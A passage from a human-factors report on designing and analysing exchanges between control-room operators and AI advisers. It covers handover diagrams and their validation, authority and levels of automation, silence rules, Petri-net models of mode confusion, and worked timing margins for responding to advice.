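The diagram is only partly responsible for such findings. For the runway assistant, Stroeve and colleagues report that the task analysis took four people two days and gave the designers no feedback on its own. It was done to prepare for the HAZOP, a guideword review. Kirwan and colleagues also got their recommendations by combining each diagram with a second method, asking how procedures, equipment, surroundings and people might cause trouble at each step. The diagram gives a team something specific to question, but the answers depend on who takes part. Kirwan and colleagues have a human-factors specialist lead the work with the design owner, an AI developer and at least one operator who has tried the system in a simulation or mock-up.

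### Comparing diagrams with what people do

A diagram of a system that doesn't exist yet is a prediction of how people will behave. Stanton and colleagues tested such predictions for cars that drive themselves on some roads and then return control to the driver. Engineers, psychologists and computer scientists held two workshops, turned their ideas into storyboards, and used the storyboards to draw diagrams of the handovers.

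In a typical diagram, the car asks whether the driver is ready. The driver stops using a tablet computer, puts it down, returns to the driving position, looks at the road and says "ready". The car then gives spoken information about hazards, lane, speed and route, and the driver repeats each item. If the reply is missing or wrong, the diagram loops back and the car tries again. Finally, the driver presses a button to take control. A simpler design gave the driver a 60-second countdown with nothing to repeat.

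The researchers tried the designs on 49 drivers in a simple simulator with a gaming seat and three screens, then on 60 drivers in a simulator built around a complete Land Rover. An experimenter worked the dialogue from behind the scenes. Analysts watched video of the drivers and sorted their behaviour into four categories:

| | Driver did it | Driver did not do it |
|---|---|---|
| **Diagram predicted it** | Hit | False alarm |
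| **Diagram did not predict it** | Miss | Correct rejection |

They combined the counts into a correlation coefficient, phi, which is 1 when prediction and behaviour match perfectly and around 0 when they are unrelated. With H for hits, M for misses, F for false alarms and C for correct rejections, the formula is:

φ = (H × C − F × M) / √((H + F)(H + M)(C + F)(C + M))

The median phi for every handover design in both simulators was above 0.8, the researchers' threshold for acceptable validity. In one design in the Land Rover, the median counts were 17 hits, 2 misses, 1 false alarm and 16 correct rejections. A driver with those counts would have a phi of 0.83. Second analysts who checked a sample of the videos agreed reasonably well with the first, with kappa values (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.77 and 0.82.

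These results are encouraging, but phi depends on the number of correct rejections, which is hard to define. The things a driver might have done but didn't are unlimited, so the count needs an artificial ceiling. Stanton and colleagues based theirs on behaviour seen in other drivers, and the paper describes the calculation in two ways, one using the pool of misses and the other using the pool of false alarms. If the driver in the example had 8 correct rejections instead of 16, with everything else unchanged, phi would fall to 0.76, below the threshold. The raw hits, misses and false alarms are therefore easier to interpret than the coefficient.

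Some of the agreement also came from the task itself. The car led the driver through a fixed dialogue and repeated itself until it got a suitable reply, so a cooperative driver would tend to do what the diagram predicted. The researchers also changed the designs and redrew the diagrams after the first experiment, so the second was more a test of improved versions than a repeat of the first.

The misses are more useful to a designer. Some drivers took control before the dialogue finished. Others said they were ready while still busy with the tablet, or put their hands on the wheel and then took them off. The designers had assumed that drivers who got into the driving position would stay in it. Stanton and colleagues suggest sensors in the steering wheel to detect when they don't.

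The same research programme later repeated the comparison on the M40 motorway in England, with usable recordings from 16 drivers. Each made three handovers, and the diagram predicted 15 steps per handover. Fourteen drivers behaved much as predicted. One took control early in one handover and skipped 13 of the predicted steps, which reduced that driver's phi to 0.49. The researchers reported trouble separating hearing a question from answering it on video, which may have inflated the scores. They also noted that hardly anyone has studied whether two analysts would draw the same diagram of the same task, although the method is more than 60 years old.

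The study's method of comparison transfers best to control rooms. A plant could draw the expected exchange between operators and their AI adviser, film operators in a simulator, and count the diagram's correct and incorrect predictions. The results probably transfer to planned, step-by-step exchanges, such as returning a pump to manual control at a set time. They are much weaker evidence about a disturbance in which several people and machines act at once, because the study included only planned, non-emergency handovers. The drivers also did not have to judge whether the car's advice was correct, which is the main job of an operator working with an AI assistant. Stanton and colleagues warn against assuming that a method valid in one field is valid in another.

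### When the AI can choose its own path

A sequence diagram shows one course of events, but an AI may be able to take many. Suppose the plant adviser can repeat its advice, change it or stay silent after each of five operator actions. That gives 3⁵ = 243 possible sequences, even if the operator's actions stay the same. An AI agent that plans its own steps and writes its own messages would have far more, and no one could list them in advance.

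Branches deal with some of this. The repeated questions in the car are a branch that returns to an earlier point. Stroeve and colleagues describe a more revealing case for the runway assistant. The controller rejects a new order and clears a departure ahead of an arriving aircraft. If the predicted landing time was right, the arriving aircraft may have to go around. If it was wrong, the controller has correctly ignored bad advice and the departure leaves on time. The controller acts the same way in both branches, so the analyst has to ask what would let the controller tell the two situations apart before speaking.

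Branches multiply quickly, and a chart with dozens of them becomes unreadable. Many branches can share a drawing because they leave the operator in the same position. If the adviser withdraws its advice, for example, the operator's next action may be the same whether a new reading or a corrected fault prompted the withdrawal. Software engineers also keep individual charts small by using a higher-level chart, described in *Message Sequence Charts and their Ilk*, that shows the order in which several simple charts can follow one another. A control-room team could draw "recommendation", "withdrawal" and "loss of connection" separately and use one overview to show which can lead to which.

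Limiting what the AI may do reduces the number of paths the diagram has to show. The runway assistant can reorder aircraft on the strips and explain why, but it can't clear one to land, because the controller does that by voice. TenneT's fixed shortlist of switching plans had a similar effect. A limit justifies leaving paths out of the diagram only if something other than the AI enforces it. For example, a connection that carries no valve commands is a stronger limit than an instruction telling the plant adviser never to operate a valve.

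Limits on what an AI adviser can do give less control over what it says. An adviser that may only send text can still send false, confusing or badly timed text, and the operator may act on it. The designers could restrict it to a small set of message types with fixed fields, so that every message could be drawn in the diagram. They would lose some of the flexibility that made a language model attractive, but this seems a reasonable trade-off for instructions that lead directly to a valve command.

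The remaining option is to draw a separate diagram for each critical scenario and accept that the set is incomplete. Kirwan and colleagues did this for changes of order, a failed connection, unexpected traffic and the shift handover. In *Investigating levels of remote operation* (2024), Parr, Harvey and colleagues show one way to choose the scenarios. The paper covers remote operators of self-driving vehicles, who may watch, assist passengers, give the vehicle instructions or drive it themselves. The researchers took scenarios from the literature and from reports of test vehicles whose automation had disengaged, then drew diagrams to see what each role would require. Once a control room had its own records of rejected advice and manual takeovers, it could use them in the same way.

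Together these measures answer the objection fairly well for a tool like the runway assistant, which has few kinds of message and no direct control over aircraft, but not for an open-ended agent. Stroeve and colleagues also exclude generative AI from their framework, so their experience with the prototype is no evidence that the method would work for such an agent. A team might have to use the diagram as a specification instead of a prediction. Separate software would compare each of the agent's messages and actions with the permitted sequences, and block anything outside them or refer it to the operator. This would contain the agent's actions, but the operator would receive the most unusual cases, often with little time to deal with them.

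## Marking who has authority at each step

An arrow in the diagram shows that the runway assistant sent the controller a new order of aircraft, but not whether the controller had to agree before the order took effect. That depends on authority, the right to decide or carry out an action at a given step, including the right to override. The runway assistant's diagram has a row for authority, and Stroeve and colleagues publish two columns of it, ten seconds apart. In the first column, the assistant has detected a fast aircraft and the controller doesn't know yet. In the second, the reordering has begun and the strips are blinking. The authority entry in both columns says that the controller is in control and is supervising the sequence. This is correct under the rules, but it doesn't show that the software has started to change the sequence without the controller's involvement.

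A more useful entry separates who may propose an action, who may decide on it, who may execute it and who answers for the outcome. For the runway assistant, the answers differ from step to step:

| Step | May propose | May decide | May execute | Answers for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict when an aircraft will land | Assistant | Assistant | Assistant | Unclear, as the developers' responsibilities are still undefined |
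| Change the order on the strips | Assistant or controller | Controller, but the assistant's order stands if the controller does nothing | Assistant | Controller |
| Clear an aircraft to land or take off | Assistant, through the order it displays | Controller | Controller, by radio | Controller |

### Levels of automation

Designers more often give the whole system a single grade. SESAR, the European research programme for air traffic management, has a scale of six levels of automation. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI applications into six categories, from 1A to 3B. Stroeve and colleagues pair the two:

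| SESAR level | EASA level | Who decides and acts | Operator's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 Low automation | 1A | The operator takes every decision and acts, with or without help in acting | Full |
| 1 Decision support | 1B | The AI supports the decision; the operator acts, with or without help | Full |
| 2 Resolution support | 2A | The AI proposes a solution; the operator approves it or chooses another, and the system carries it out under the operator's direction | Full |
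| 3 Conditional automation | 2B | The AI selects and carries out solutions; the operator overrides or improves the unsuitable ones | Partial |
| 4 Confined automation | 3A | The AI decides and acts within a set scope; the operator steps in if the AI asks | Limited |
| 5 Full automation | 3B | The AI decides and acts alone | No operator |

At every level the system fully supports perception and analysis, so the levels differ only in decisions, actions and authority.

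The runway assistant is at level 2, or 2A. This grade fits the system as a whole, because the controller can reject any order it proposes, but it fits the individual steps less well. Clearances are closer to level 0 or 1, because the controller gives them by voice. Reordering the strips looks more like level 3, because the software selects and displays the new order, and the controller overrides it if it seems wrong. These step grades are an inference from the prototype's behaviour, and EASA might grade the steps differently. Someone who knew only that the assistant was "2A" could reasonably assume that nothing changes until the controller approves it, but the software reorders the strips without waiting for approval.

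Another prototype from the same project, an assistant for flight crews who have to divert, is graded 2A/2B, which covers both full and partial authority. A single grade helps a team work out which of EASA's objectives apply to a design, but on the diagram the analyst should write the level beside each step.

### Dividing the work between people and machines

Function allocation means deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines. Its best-known tool is the Fitts list of 1951, which describes humans as better at judgement, improvisation and detecting faint signals, and machines as better at repetitive work, calculation and fast, precise responses. Much of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on function allocation is based on a 1983 report. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) is a review by five of the commission's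 staff, who looked for later research that would justify an update. It is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

The reviewers screened 8,729 sources and kept 123. About 39 per cent used qualitative methods, which describe possible divisions of work and often rely on expert judgement. Another 24 per cent used quantitative methods, such as measuring performance in a simulation, and 27 per cent mixed the two. Quantitative methods first appeared about five years after qualitative ones, but the reviewers found no statistically meaningful shift towards measurement over time.

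Few of the papers cite the Fitts list, but its influence persists. Nearly all those that discuss how to keep people involved recommend leaving decisions to humans and routine work to machines. Most of the literature also favours a moderate level of automation, in which the machine either acts after a person approves (management by consent) or acts, informs the person and allows a limited time to intervene (management by exception).

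The 111 papers that discuss keeping people involved also favor dynamic allocation, in which the division of work changes during the job. In one method for assembling devices, a robot took over more tasks when its human partner slowed down or made too many errors, then gave them back when the partner recovered. In a control room, the authority marks on the diagram could therefore change during a scenario, and the analyst would have to show what triggers the change and how the operator learns of it.

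The review by Dickerson and colleagues is a good guide to expert opinion, but the agreement it found among these papers can't settle which allocation is safest. The review counted researchers' recommendations and did not compare accident rates or errors under different allocations. To keep the work manageable, Dickerson and colleagues also dropped every search term that returned more than 1,000 results, and they give function allocation and levels of automation as examples of topics that broad. They partly made up for this by searching the reference lists of the included papers, which added 44 sources.

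Dickerson and colleagues also found that existing methods treat people, intelligent machines and the plant's own safety features as separate categories. This matters for the diagram because one emergency can involve all three. For example, no single level of automation describes the response to a ruptured steam generator tube. The reactor normally shuts down automatically, and the operator shuts it down if that fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, though automation could do this instead. Meanwhile, natural circulation moves cooling water over the fuel without a command from anyone.

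In *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines*, NASA researchers Neogi, Graydon and colleagues object more broadly to dividing work by comparing abilities. They argue that such comparisons consider the human or the machine and neglect the interaction between them. They add that people often misquote the Fitts report as calling humans poor monitors in general, when it called them poor passive monitors. If the passive role is part of the problem, a better design could help, and the analyst needs a way to find out what that design should provide.

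### What operator and AI need from each other

Interdependence analysis, which Matthew Johnson and colleagues developed for teams of people and robots, is one way to mark who has authority at each step. For each task, the analyst judges whether each person or machine could do it reliably alone, alone but less reliably, only with help, or not at all. The analyst then asks what the others could contribute, and whether their help is essential or only makes the work more reliable or efficient.

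For each useful combination, the analyst works out what the partners must be able to observe, predict and direct. Observing covers the partner's state and progress as well as the task itself. Predicting means knowing enough about what the partner will do next to plan around it. Directing means being able to influence the partner, for example by asking it to wait. For the invented plant adviser, part of the table might look like this:

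| Task | Who can do it | Who can support | Must observe | Must predict | Must direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the tank level | Adviser; operator, less reliably over a long shift | The other one | Operator: the readings in use and their age | Operator: how early a warning will come | Operator: ask for a new calculation |
| Check that the recirculation line is open | Colleague near the pump | Operator, by radio | Adviser: the colleague's answer | Operator: how long the answer will take | Operator: ask the colleague to look again |
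| Close the inlet valve | Operator | Adviser, by confirming that its advice still stands | Operator: any withdrawal; adviser: that the operator has started | Operator: when the advice might change | Adviser: ask the operator to stop |

The operator and the colleague are responsible for the radio check in the second row, but the adviser also needs the result, which a simple division of labour would not show. Without the colleague's answer, the adviser has to rely on the indicator that sometimes sticks. The designers could give the operator a button to record the answer, though this would add another action during a busy few minutes.

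The entries depend on the judgement of whoever fills in the table, and a full analysis of a control room would be long. The table also has no time axis, so it can't replace the sequence diagram. It is most useful for steps where authority passes between the human and the AI, because each "must observe" entry corresponds to a message that should be in the diagram.

### When the operator does nothing

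A silence rule determines what happens when the operator neither accepts nor rejects a proposal. Silence counts as rejection under management by consent and as acceptance under management by exception.

The runway assistant treats the controller's silence as refusal for clearances and as consent for the order of the strips. No aircraft receives a clearance until the controller speaks. When the strip order changes, the changed strips blink for ten seconds, and the new order stays unless the controller objects. The controller has full authority over the sequence the whole time, but the sequence can change without the controller doing anything.

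Suppose two controllers each receive the change that moves BAW412 ahead of KLM321. One reads it, agrees and carries on working. The other is watching something near the runway and doesn't see it. After ten seconds both would have the same strips and the same record of inputs, so the record wouldn't show whether a controller had agreed with the change or missed it. Their next clicks may not show this either, because a controller who simply follows the displayed order will also let BAW412 land first. This is an inference from how the prototype works, and the trials did not measure it.

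Some evidence suggests that people overlook the changes. In the first validation, some participants missed the arrows. In spring 2025, eight controllers tried the final prototype in a full simulator of the Alicante tower, and the suggestions from those sessions included making sequence changes more prominent. Neither trial gives a rate for missed changes, so it is unknown how often silence meant agreement. Yet the diagram shows the controller becoming aware of the reordering within ten seconds, and its row for the software's view of the situation also shows the controller as informed. An analyst should treat both entries as assumptions to test.

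The blinking is ambiguous because, according to the design team, the strips also blink when a controller does something that looks unsafe, and an exclamation mark appears beside the strip. Controllers in the simulator sessions wanted clearer meanings for both signals. A controller who notices blinking strips from across the desk could mistake a proposal for a warning, or vice versa.

Anyone who uses the records to judge the assistant could overestimate how often controllers approve of its changes. Suppose the assistant changes the order 100 times and controllers follow 90 of the changes. If they never noticed 20 of those 90, they knowingly accepted only 70 per cent of the changes.

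Restoring the old order after ten seconds, which would treat silence as rejection, would be a poor remedy here because the assistant moved BAW412 forward to avoid the narrow gap in that order. An accept button would give a clearer record, and a team that reviewed the prototype with controllers suggested considering one. However, it would add back the step that the present design saves the controller, and people can learn to press a button without reading. A compromise would be to keep the new order but show it as unconfirmed until the controller does something that suggests they have seen it, such as moving the mouse over the strip to open the explanation. No rule for silence is best everywhere, so the designers have to ask which state is safer if the operator has seen nothing. The diagram should show the time limit, what happens when it expires and what the system records.

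### Override, handback and conflicting commands

The controller can override the assistant by giving aircraft different instructions, or turn it off, but these powers are of little use to someone who is unsure when to use them. Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, points out that an operator can understand a situation correctly and still not know whether they may act on it. In the paper's hypothetical example, operators in a remote control room for driverless mining trucks can't tell whether to step in or wait for the system to correct itself. In an improved version, the screen shows the reason for the truck's behaviour and offers the operator three options: observe, intervene or escalate. Because the example is hypothetical, its improved results aren't evidence that the design works, but the same three options could be clearly marked beside a step in a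 sequence diagram.

The analyst also has to show how the machine detects an override and how it gets control back. *What the heck is it doing?*, by Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais, describes a drone test in France in July 2011 that went wrong at both points. The drone was flying to its first waypoint, alpha, when it began to rain. A safety pilot took over with a switch that cut off the automation, but the drone's software could not detect the switch's position. While bringing the drone in to land, the safety pilot happened to fly it over alpha. The software registered the waypoint as reached and moved on to the next phase of the plan.

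When the rain stopped, the safety pilot handed control back. The crew expected the drone to resume its flight to alpha, but it headed for the second waypoint, beta. They thought it had failed and began to panic. None of the roughly dozen other team members involved in the test worked out what the drone was doing.

Pizziol and colleagues model the incident with a Petri net, a diagram of places, which represent states, and transitions, which represent events. A token in a place means the state currently holds. A transition can fire only if every place leading into it has a token. Firing removes those tokens and puts new ones in the places that follow. If a necessary token can never arrive, the transition is dead and that part of the net is in deadlock.

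The software and the human crew each started with a token in "phase 1". Reaching alpha moved the software's token to "phase 2" and sent a message to the ground station, which should have moved the crew's token too. But the crew's transition also needed a token in "normal automatic flight", and the safety pilot's takeover had removed it. The message therefore had no effect, and because it was sent only once, the crew's token was stuck in phase 1.

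The same paper models an autopilot on an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed the autopilot to level off there. Near the target, the autopilot changed to its levelling-off mode and disarmed the original setting. The pilot then selected a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling-off mode. In the model, the autopilot can hold the target altitude only if there is a token in either the "armed" or the "levelling off" place, and by then both were empty. The aircraft kept climbing, and the pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

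Pizziol and colleagues generalise from these cases to two agents, A and B, who must both know whether a device is in state 1 or state 2. Each agent has a token that represents their current knowledge. In a sound design, the change to state 2 requires both tokens to be in state 1 and moves them together. In a faulty design, A can also make a hidden change that moves only A's token. If B's next action requires both tokens to be in state 1, that action can then never happen.

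One remedy is to remove A's right to make the change alone, so that both must take part. The other is to inform B, but this is uncertain if B is a person, because people can miss or misread a message. The model represents this uncertainty with an uncertain token, which might be in either of B's places. The runway assistant relies on the second remedy when it blinks. Without an acknowledgement from the controller, the token is still uncertain when the blinking stops.

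A search for deadlocks might not catch the runway problem. A controller who missed the new order can still clear an aircraft, so the net does not deadlock. To catch it, the analyst would have to make knowledge of the current order a condition for giving the clearance. Pizziol and colleagues concede that listing every mismatch in meaning between two agents is unrealistic. They also drew their nets after the surprises had happened, and left forecasting conflicts to later work. The method seems best suited to takeovers and handbacks, where a fixed sequence of modes makes it practical to check every combination.

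Both cases are conflicts of knowledge, but agents can also conflict because they have different goals or need the same limited resource. If the plant adviser could operate valves itself, it might close the inlet while the operator was opening it to refill the tank. The diagram would then need to show which command takes priority and how the overruled agent is notified. A rule that the latest command takes priority would be simple to build, but it could let the adviser undo the operator's deliberate override a few seconds later.

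### When one agent acts and another is responsible

Giving the operator the last word can add monitoring to the operator's work. Neogi and colleagues define a mismatch of authority and responsibility as a case where one agent is allowed to perform an activity but another is responsible for the outcome. The responsible agent then has to monitor the other. Their example is an electric aircraft that takes off vertically, flies on its wings and slows to a hover before landing. Because pilots had trouble controlling this transition, designers proposed an automatic hover mode. Some versions could make the pilot check the displays frequently, for instance if the mode engages by itself below a certain speed. The diagram should show this checking as work in the pilot's lane.

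For the runway assistant, Stroeve and colleagues consider who might be legally liable after an accident. They expect liability to be fairly simple to assign if the AI makes a serious error that the controller can't override, or if the controller makes a serious error while working without the AI. It is harder to assign if the controller trusts a wrong recommendation, or ignores a safe one and makes matters worse. The controller is in full command at level 2A and could be liable in both cases.

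Blaming the controller may be unfair. An airport might accept more traffic because the assistant usually works well, leaving the controller less time to check its advice. Aviation's "just culture" principle holds that an organisation shouldn't blame a controller for doing what another controller would probably have done. A misleading explanation or a lack of training in recognising the AI's errors would also count in the controller's favour. Stroeve and colleagues call their analysis speculative and recommend testing such cases in mock legal proceedings before an accident happens.

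In both of the harder cases, the controller decided to trust or ignore the advice. Under the silence rule, the controller might instead never have seen the advice, and so made no decision. A director of the air traffic organisation that helped develop the assistant told Stroeve and colleagues that, after an incident, the organisation would relieve the controller, suspend the AI and store the AI's logs. Investigators could use those logs to see which order was on the strips and what the controller clicked, but under the present design they would have trouble proving that the controller had accepted any advice.

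The mismatch would be greater if the plant adviser could close the inlet valve after 30 seconds without a response, with the operator still responsible for the pump. In that time, the operator would have to notice the message, radio the colleague and hear whether the recirculation line was open. If the colleague took a minute to answer, the operator would be responsible for a decision they had no real chance to make. Because naming the operator as the person in charge would not by itself protect the pump, the plant could require the operator's consent before the valve closed, or have the control system block the closure until someone had confirmed that the line was open.

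## Timing rapid exchanges between operator and AI

To judge whether 30 seconds is enough to stop a valve from closing, analysts need to know what the operator looks at, decides and does in that time. An interaction sequence diagram with a time scale shows when messages arrive, but not how much thinking the operator does between reading a number on a screen and making a decision about the plant. Lundberg and Johansson (2020) propose a notation for this, the Joint Control Framework, in *A framework for describing interaction between human operators and autonomous, automated, and manual control systems*.

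### Putting the operator's thinking on a timeline

The analyst starts by listing the processes that need control and who or what controls them. For a controller with two approaching aircraft, each aircraft is a separate process, and part of the job is to fit both into one plan. The analyst then sorts the controller's perceptions, decisions and actions into six levels of cognitive control. The examples below follow those that Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*, give for air traffic between airports:

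| Level | What it concerns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Frames | What kind of situation this is | Two aircraft are in conflict |
| 5 Effects | The goals | Safe and efficient traffic |
| 4 Values | Priorities and measures of performance | Safety comes before efficiency |
| 3 Generic | Reusable plans and procedures | How to take over an aircraft from another sector |
| 2 Implementation | A plan fitted to the circumstances | A route that suits this aircraft's weight and turning radius |
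| 1 Physical | Objects and direct actions | An aircraft's position; an instruction by radio |

The notation, called the Score, looks like a musical stave with six lines, one for each level. Time runs from left to right. The analyst marks the points where the operator can receive information, make a decision or affect the process. Each process can have its own Score, so the analyst can see when two processes need the operator's attention at once.

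The vertical gaps show what operators have to work out for themselves. For example, if an operator decides to put safety ahead of efficiency (level 4) but can only set the speed of one vehicle (level 1), the operator has to work out which speed would achieve that aim.

Lundberg and Johansson try the notation on two episodes, the first of which is a landing clearance in a tower simulator. The controller reads an aircraft's position and call sign on the radar (level 1) and recognises that it is ready to land (level 6). The controller reads the wind (level 1), decides whether it suits the landing plan (level 3) and tells the pilot. The controller then scans the runway in several glances (level 1), decides that it is clear (level 2), concludes that the aircraft can land (level 6) and gives the clearance. All the information arrives at the lowest level, so the controller does all the interpreting.

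The other episode comes from a design concept for managing drones over a city. The software calculates congestion, a level 4 measure, and shows it on a heat map. The operator decides at the same level whether the congestion is acceptable and sets a limit, and the software then lets fewer drones take off. The information, the decision and the control are all at level 4. But an operator who doubts the software's choice of flights has to drop to level 1, look at the drones one by one and overrule individual refusals.

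In the tower, the difficulty is working up from details to their meaning, while with the drones it is working down from a summary to the facts behind it. An AI adviser mostly creates the second kind of work, because a recommendation may take seconds to read but much longer to verify. The Score shows where this work occurs, but the two episodes don't establish how long it takes. Lundberg and Johansson had not yet used the framework in a complete design cycle or measured how much effort it requires from analysts.

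### Forty seconds to act

The plant adviser can show how the durations add up. Suppose it detects rising pressure in a vessel and recommends closing the feed valve. If nobody acts, the pressure reaches the relief setting 40 seconds after detection, and a relief valve opens to vent the vessel. All the plant figures in this example are illustrative, including the times for each step:

| Step | What happens | Mean | Standard deviation |
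|---|---|---|---|
| Machine delay | The adviser calculates and displays its advice | 1 s | Fixed |
| Notice | The operator sees that there is new advice | 4 s | 2 s |
| Read | The operator takes in what it recommends | 8 s | 3 s |
| Check | The operator compares it with the plant's readings | 10 s | 4 s |
| Act | The operator closes the valve | 5 s | 2 s |

The steps take 28 seconds on average. The time margin, which is the time available minus the time needed, is therefore 12 seconds. That looks comfortable, but some responses will be slower than average, and the standard deviations describe how widely they spread. If the four human steps vary independently, the standard deviation of the total is:

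√(2² + 3² + 4² + 2²) = √33 ≈ 5.7 s

The margin is about 2.1 of these standard deviations. If the total is roughly normally distributed, the response will overrun in about 1.8 per cent of events, or one in 55.

The weak point of this estimate is its assumption that the times for each step vary independently. An operator who is tired, new to the plant or surrounded by other alarms will probably be slow at every step. In the extreme case, where all the steps slow down together, the standard deviations add directly to give 11 seconds, and the chance of an overrun rises to about 14 per cent, although the average response still takes 28 seconds. Without data on how the steps vary together, an analyst should report the chance of an overrun both for independent steps and for this extreme case.

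The bell curve can also fail to account for an occasional long delay. Suppose that one time in ten the operator is on the telephone and takes 20 seconds instead of 4 to notice the advice. On those occasions the mean response time is 44 seconds and the chance of an overrun is about 76 per cent. Even if the steps are otherwise independent, the overall chance of an overrun rises from 1.8 to about 9 per cent.

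An overrun here means the relief valve opens before the operator has finished, so the vessel still has some protection. The response can also fail in other ways, and human reliability analysis has its own methods for estimating failure under time pressure.

### When the advice changes

Suppose the operator has just finished checking when new readings arrive and the adviser recommends a different valve. The operator has to read and check again, which adds 18 seconds and raises the mean to 46 seconds, 6 seconds too long. The standard deviation, again assuming independence, is √(33 + 3² + 4²) ≈ 7.6 seconds. The chance of an overrun is therefore about 78 per cent, whereas without the revision the response nearly always succeeds. This estimate is favourable because it assumes that the operator notices the change at once and that the adviser needs no extra time to make it.

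Revising the advice earlier would waste less work. The operator still needs 23 seconds on average to read, check and act after the new advice appears. If the new advice appears more than 17 seconds after detection, the average operator will be too late. To keep the chance of an overrun below 5 per cent, it would have to appear within about 8 seconds, when a typical operator would still be reading the original advice.

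Better engineering can reduce revisions but can't eliminate them. Lundberg and Johansson argue that a system would have to anticipate events perfectly to always provide the right information at the right time. The analyst should therefore mark on the diagram the last moment when the operator could still deal with a revision.

The calculation also assumes that the operator starts again when the advice changes. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) reports that stress can make people more committed to their initial choice. An operator under stress might close the valve named in the original recommendation with 10 seconds to spare, and a timing analysis alone would count this as a success.

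### How time pressure affects the decision

According to Neerincx and colleagues, people under time pressure also attend to fewer cues, rely more on rules of thumb and may settle for less evidence. Relying on rules of thumb isn't always harmful, since experts' rules can work well under uncertainty. The 10-second check could shrink to 3 seconds as the pressure approached the relief setting, which would make an overrun less likely but also reduce the chance of catching bad advice. Neerincx and colleagues drew on published research and two expert workshops and ran no experiment of their own, so their paper is more useful for deciding which effects to look for than for estimating their size.

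*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives some idea of how much time pressure affects reliance on AI advice, though it studied pathology rather than control rooms. It measured how far 28 participants moved towards an AI's advice, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). The average rose modestly under time pressure, from 0.48 to 0.54.

*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) reports a much larger effect from false advice. People were right about 87 per cent of the time when an AI gave instant, correct advice, but only about 50 per cent of the time when the instant advice was deliberately misleading and the workload was high. The paper attributes the drop to the speed of the advice, which left people no time to think. However, the study compared a fast, less accurate AI with a slow, accurate one, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from that of accuracy.

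It may also matter whether operators have time to think before or after the AI's suggestion appears. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on emergency medical services, cites earlier studies in which people relied more on an AI if they had little time to look at the situation before seeing its suggestion. Having enough time afterwards made them less likely to follow it blindly. This is a reason for the plant adviser to display the pressure trend as soon as pressure starts to rise, even if the recommendation isn't ready.

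### Where real times come from

A simulator lets analysts time each step from video and computer records, and stage events that would be too dangerous to cause in a working plant. But operators in a simulator expect something to happen, so they are likely to notice the adviser's message sooner than they would in the sixth hour of a quiet night shift. The results can therefore overstate the margin.

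Logs from a working control room avoid this problem because nobody is performing for a test. They record when a message appeared and when the operator clicked, but not when the operator first saw the message or what they did in between. A 25-second gap could be a careful check, or a phone call followed by a hasty check. Operators who agree with the runway assistant may not click at all, which leaves no response to time. *Untangling complexity*, a paper on air traffic control, proposes combining the Joint Control Framework with software that searches for recurring sequences of events, which could help analysts interpret such records. Logs also contain few serious emergencies, the cases that matter most.

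Experts can estimate how long exchanges with a system will take before it exists. In *Modelling operator control work across traffic management domains*, Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues (2024) held workshops where experienced operators from air, sea and rail traffic control wrote their perceptions, decisions and actions on sticky notes and arranged them along a timeline for a difficult but realistic situation. In all three scenarios, signs of the problem had been visible for some time before the operator noticed them, and in the air and sea scenarios a telephone call distracted the operator. An estimate that starts when the operator notices the problem would leave out this delay.

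Lundberg and colleagues warn that the exact timing of events was not their focus. They chose workshops partly because the situations they studied are rare and hard to reproduce on demand in a simulation. Workshops are good for identifying steps and their order, but they provide weak evidence of how long each step takes. Experts may also describe an episode as it goes without interruptions.

*ATIM* (Xiao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts how long an operator takes to act in a digital nuclear control room from the features of the interface. The model adds up the time for visual search, thinking, movement and interaction with the system. The paper reports that the model, calibrated on data from a digital control room environment, also worked well on data it had not seen. This could help a team compare two screen layouts before building either. Using the model to estimate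 how long an operator spends wondering whether an AI is wrong would be risky unless the calibration data included that kind of doubt.

Analysts can start with estimates and then measure the steps that affect the result most. In the pressure example, the check accounts for 16 of the 33 units under the square root, or nearly half of the variation. Timing it in a simulator would therefore improve the calculation more than timing how long the operator takes to reach for the valve control. Analysts should also measure how often operators detect bad advice, because a fast check has little value if it misses the error.

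### Making the exchange fit the time

Designers can hold the advice stable, warn earlier, shorten the check or automate the step. The table compares two of these changes with the original design, again with illustrative figures and independent step times:

| Design | Overrun with no revision | Overrun with one revision |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 40 s available | 1.8% | 78% |
| Warn 10 s earlier, with 50 s available | Below 0.1% | 30% |
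| Halve the check to 5 s (standard deviation 2 s) | Below 0.1% | 25% |

Keeping the advice stable helps more than either of the other changes because it moves a design from the right-hand column to the left. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) describes a suitable technique used in CODA, a prototype assistant that takes over more or less routine work as demand changes. CODA has separate thresholds for increasing and reducing its share of the work, and the condition must last for a minimum time before that share changes, so it doesn't switch back and forth when demand hovers around a single limit. Similarly, the plant adviser could recommend closing the valve when the predicted time to the relief setting falls to 40 seconds, but withdraw the recommendation only after the prediction has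 stayed above 60 seconds for 5 seconds.

The disadvantage is that the operator may be acting on advice that the adviser's data no longer supports. The design would need an exception for advice that has become dangerous, and a guideword review should examine unstable advice as a separate failure. For less urgent changes, the adviser could wait until the operator finishes a step. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace*, an air traffic design based on the Joint Control Framework, also adapts the timing of messages to the operator's situation. To do this, the software has to detect what the operator is doing. Lundberg and Johansson think it could infer more from the operator's actions than from their gaze, because different tasks can involve similar gaze patterns.

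An earlier warning gives the operator more time but depends on a longer forecast. Air traffic controllers face this trade-off with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. Lundberg, Nylin and colleagues explain that its predictions are better over short periods, and that some conflicts it detects early never happen. The plant adviser might gain 10 seconds but have to revise its advice more often. With one revision, the warning would have to come about 22 seconds earlier to bring the chance of an overrun back to 1.8 per cent.

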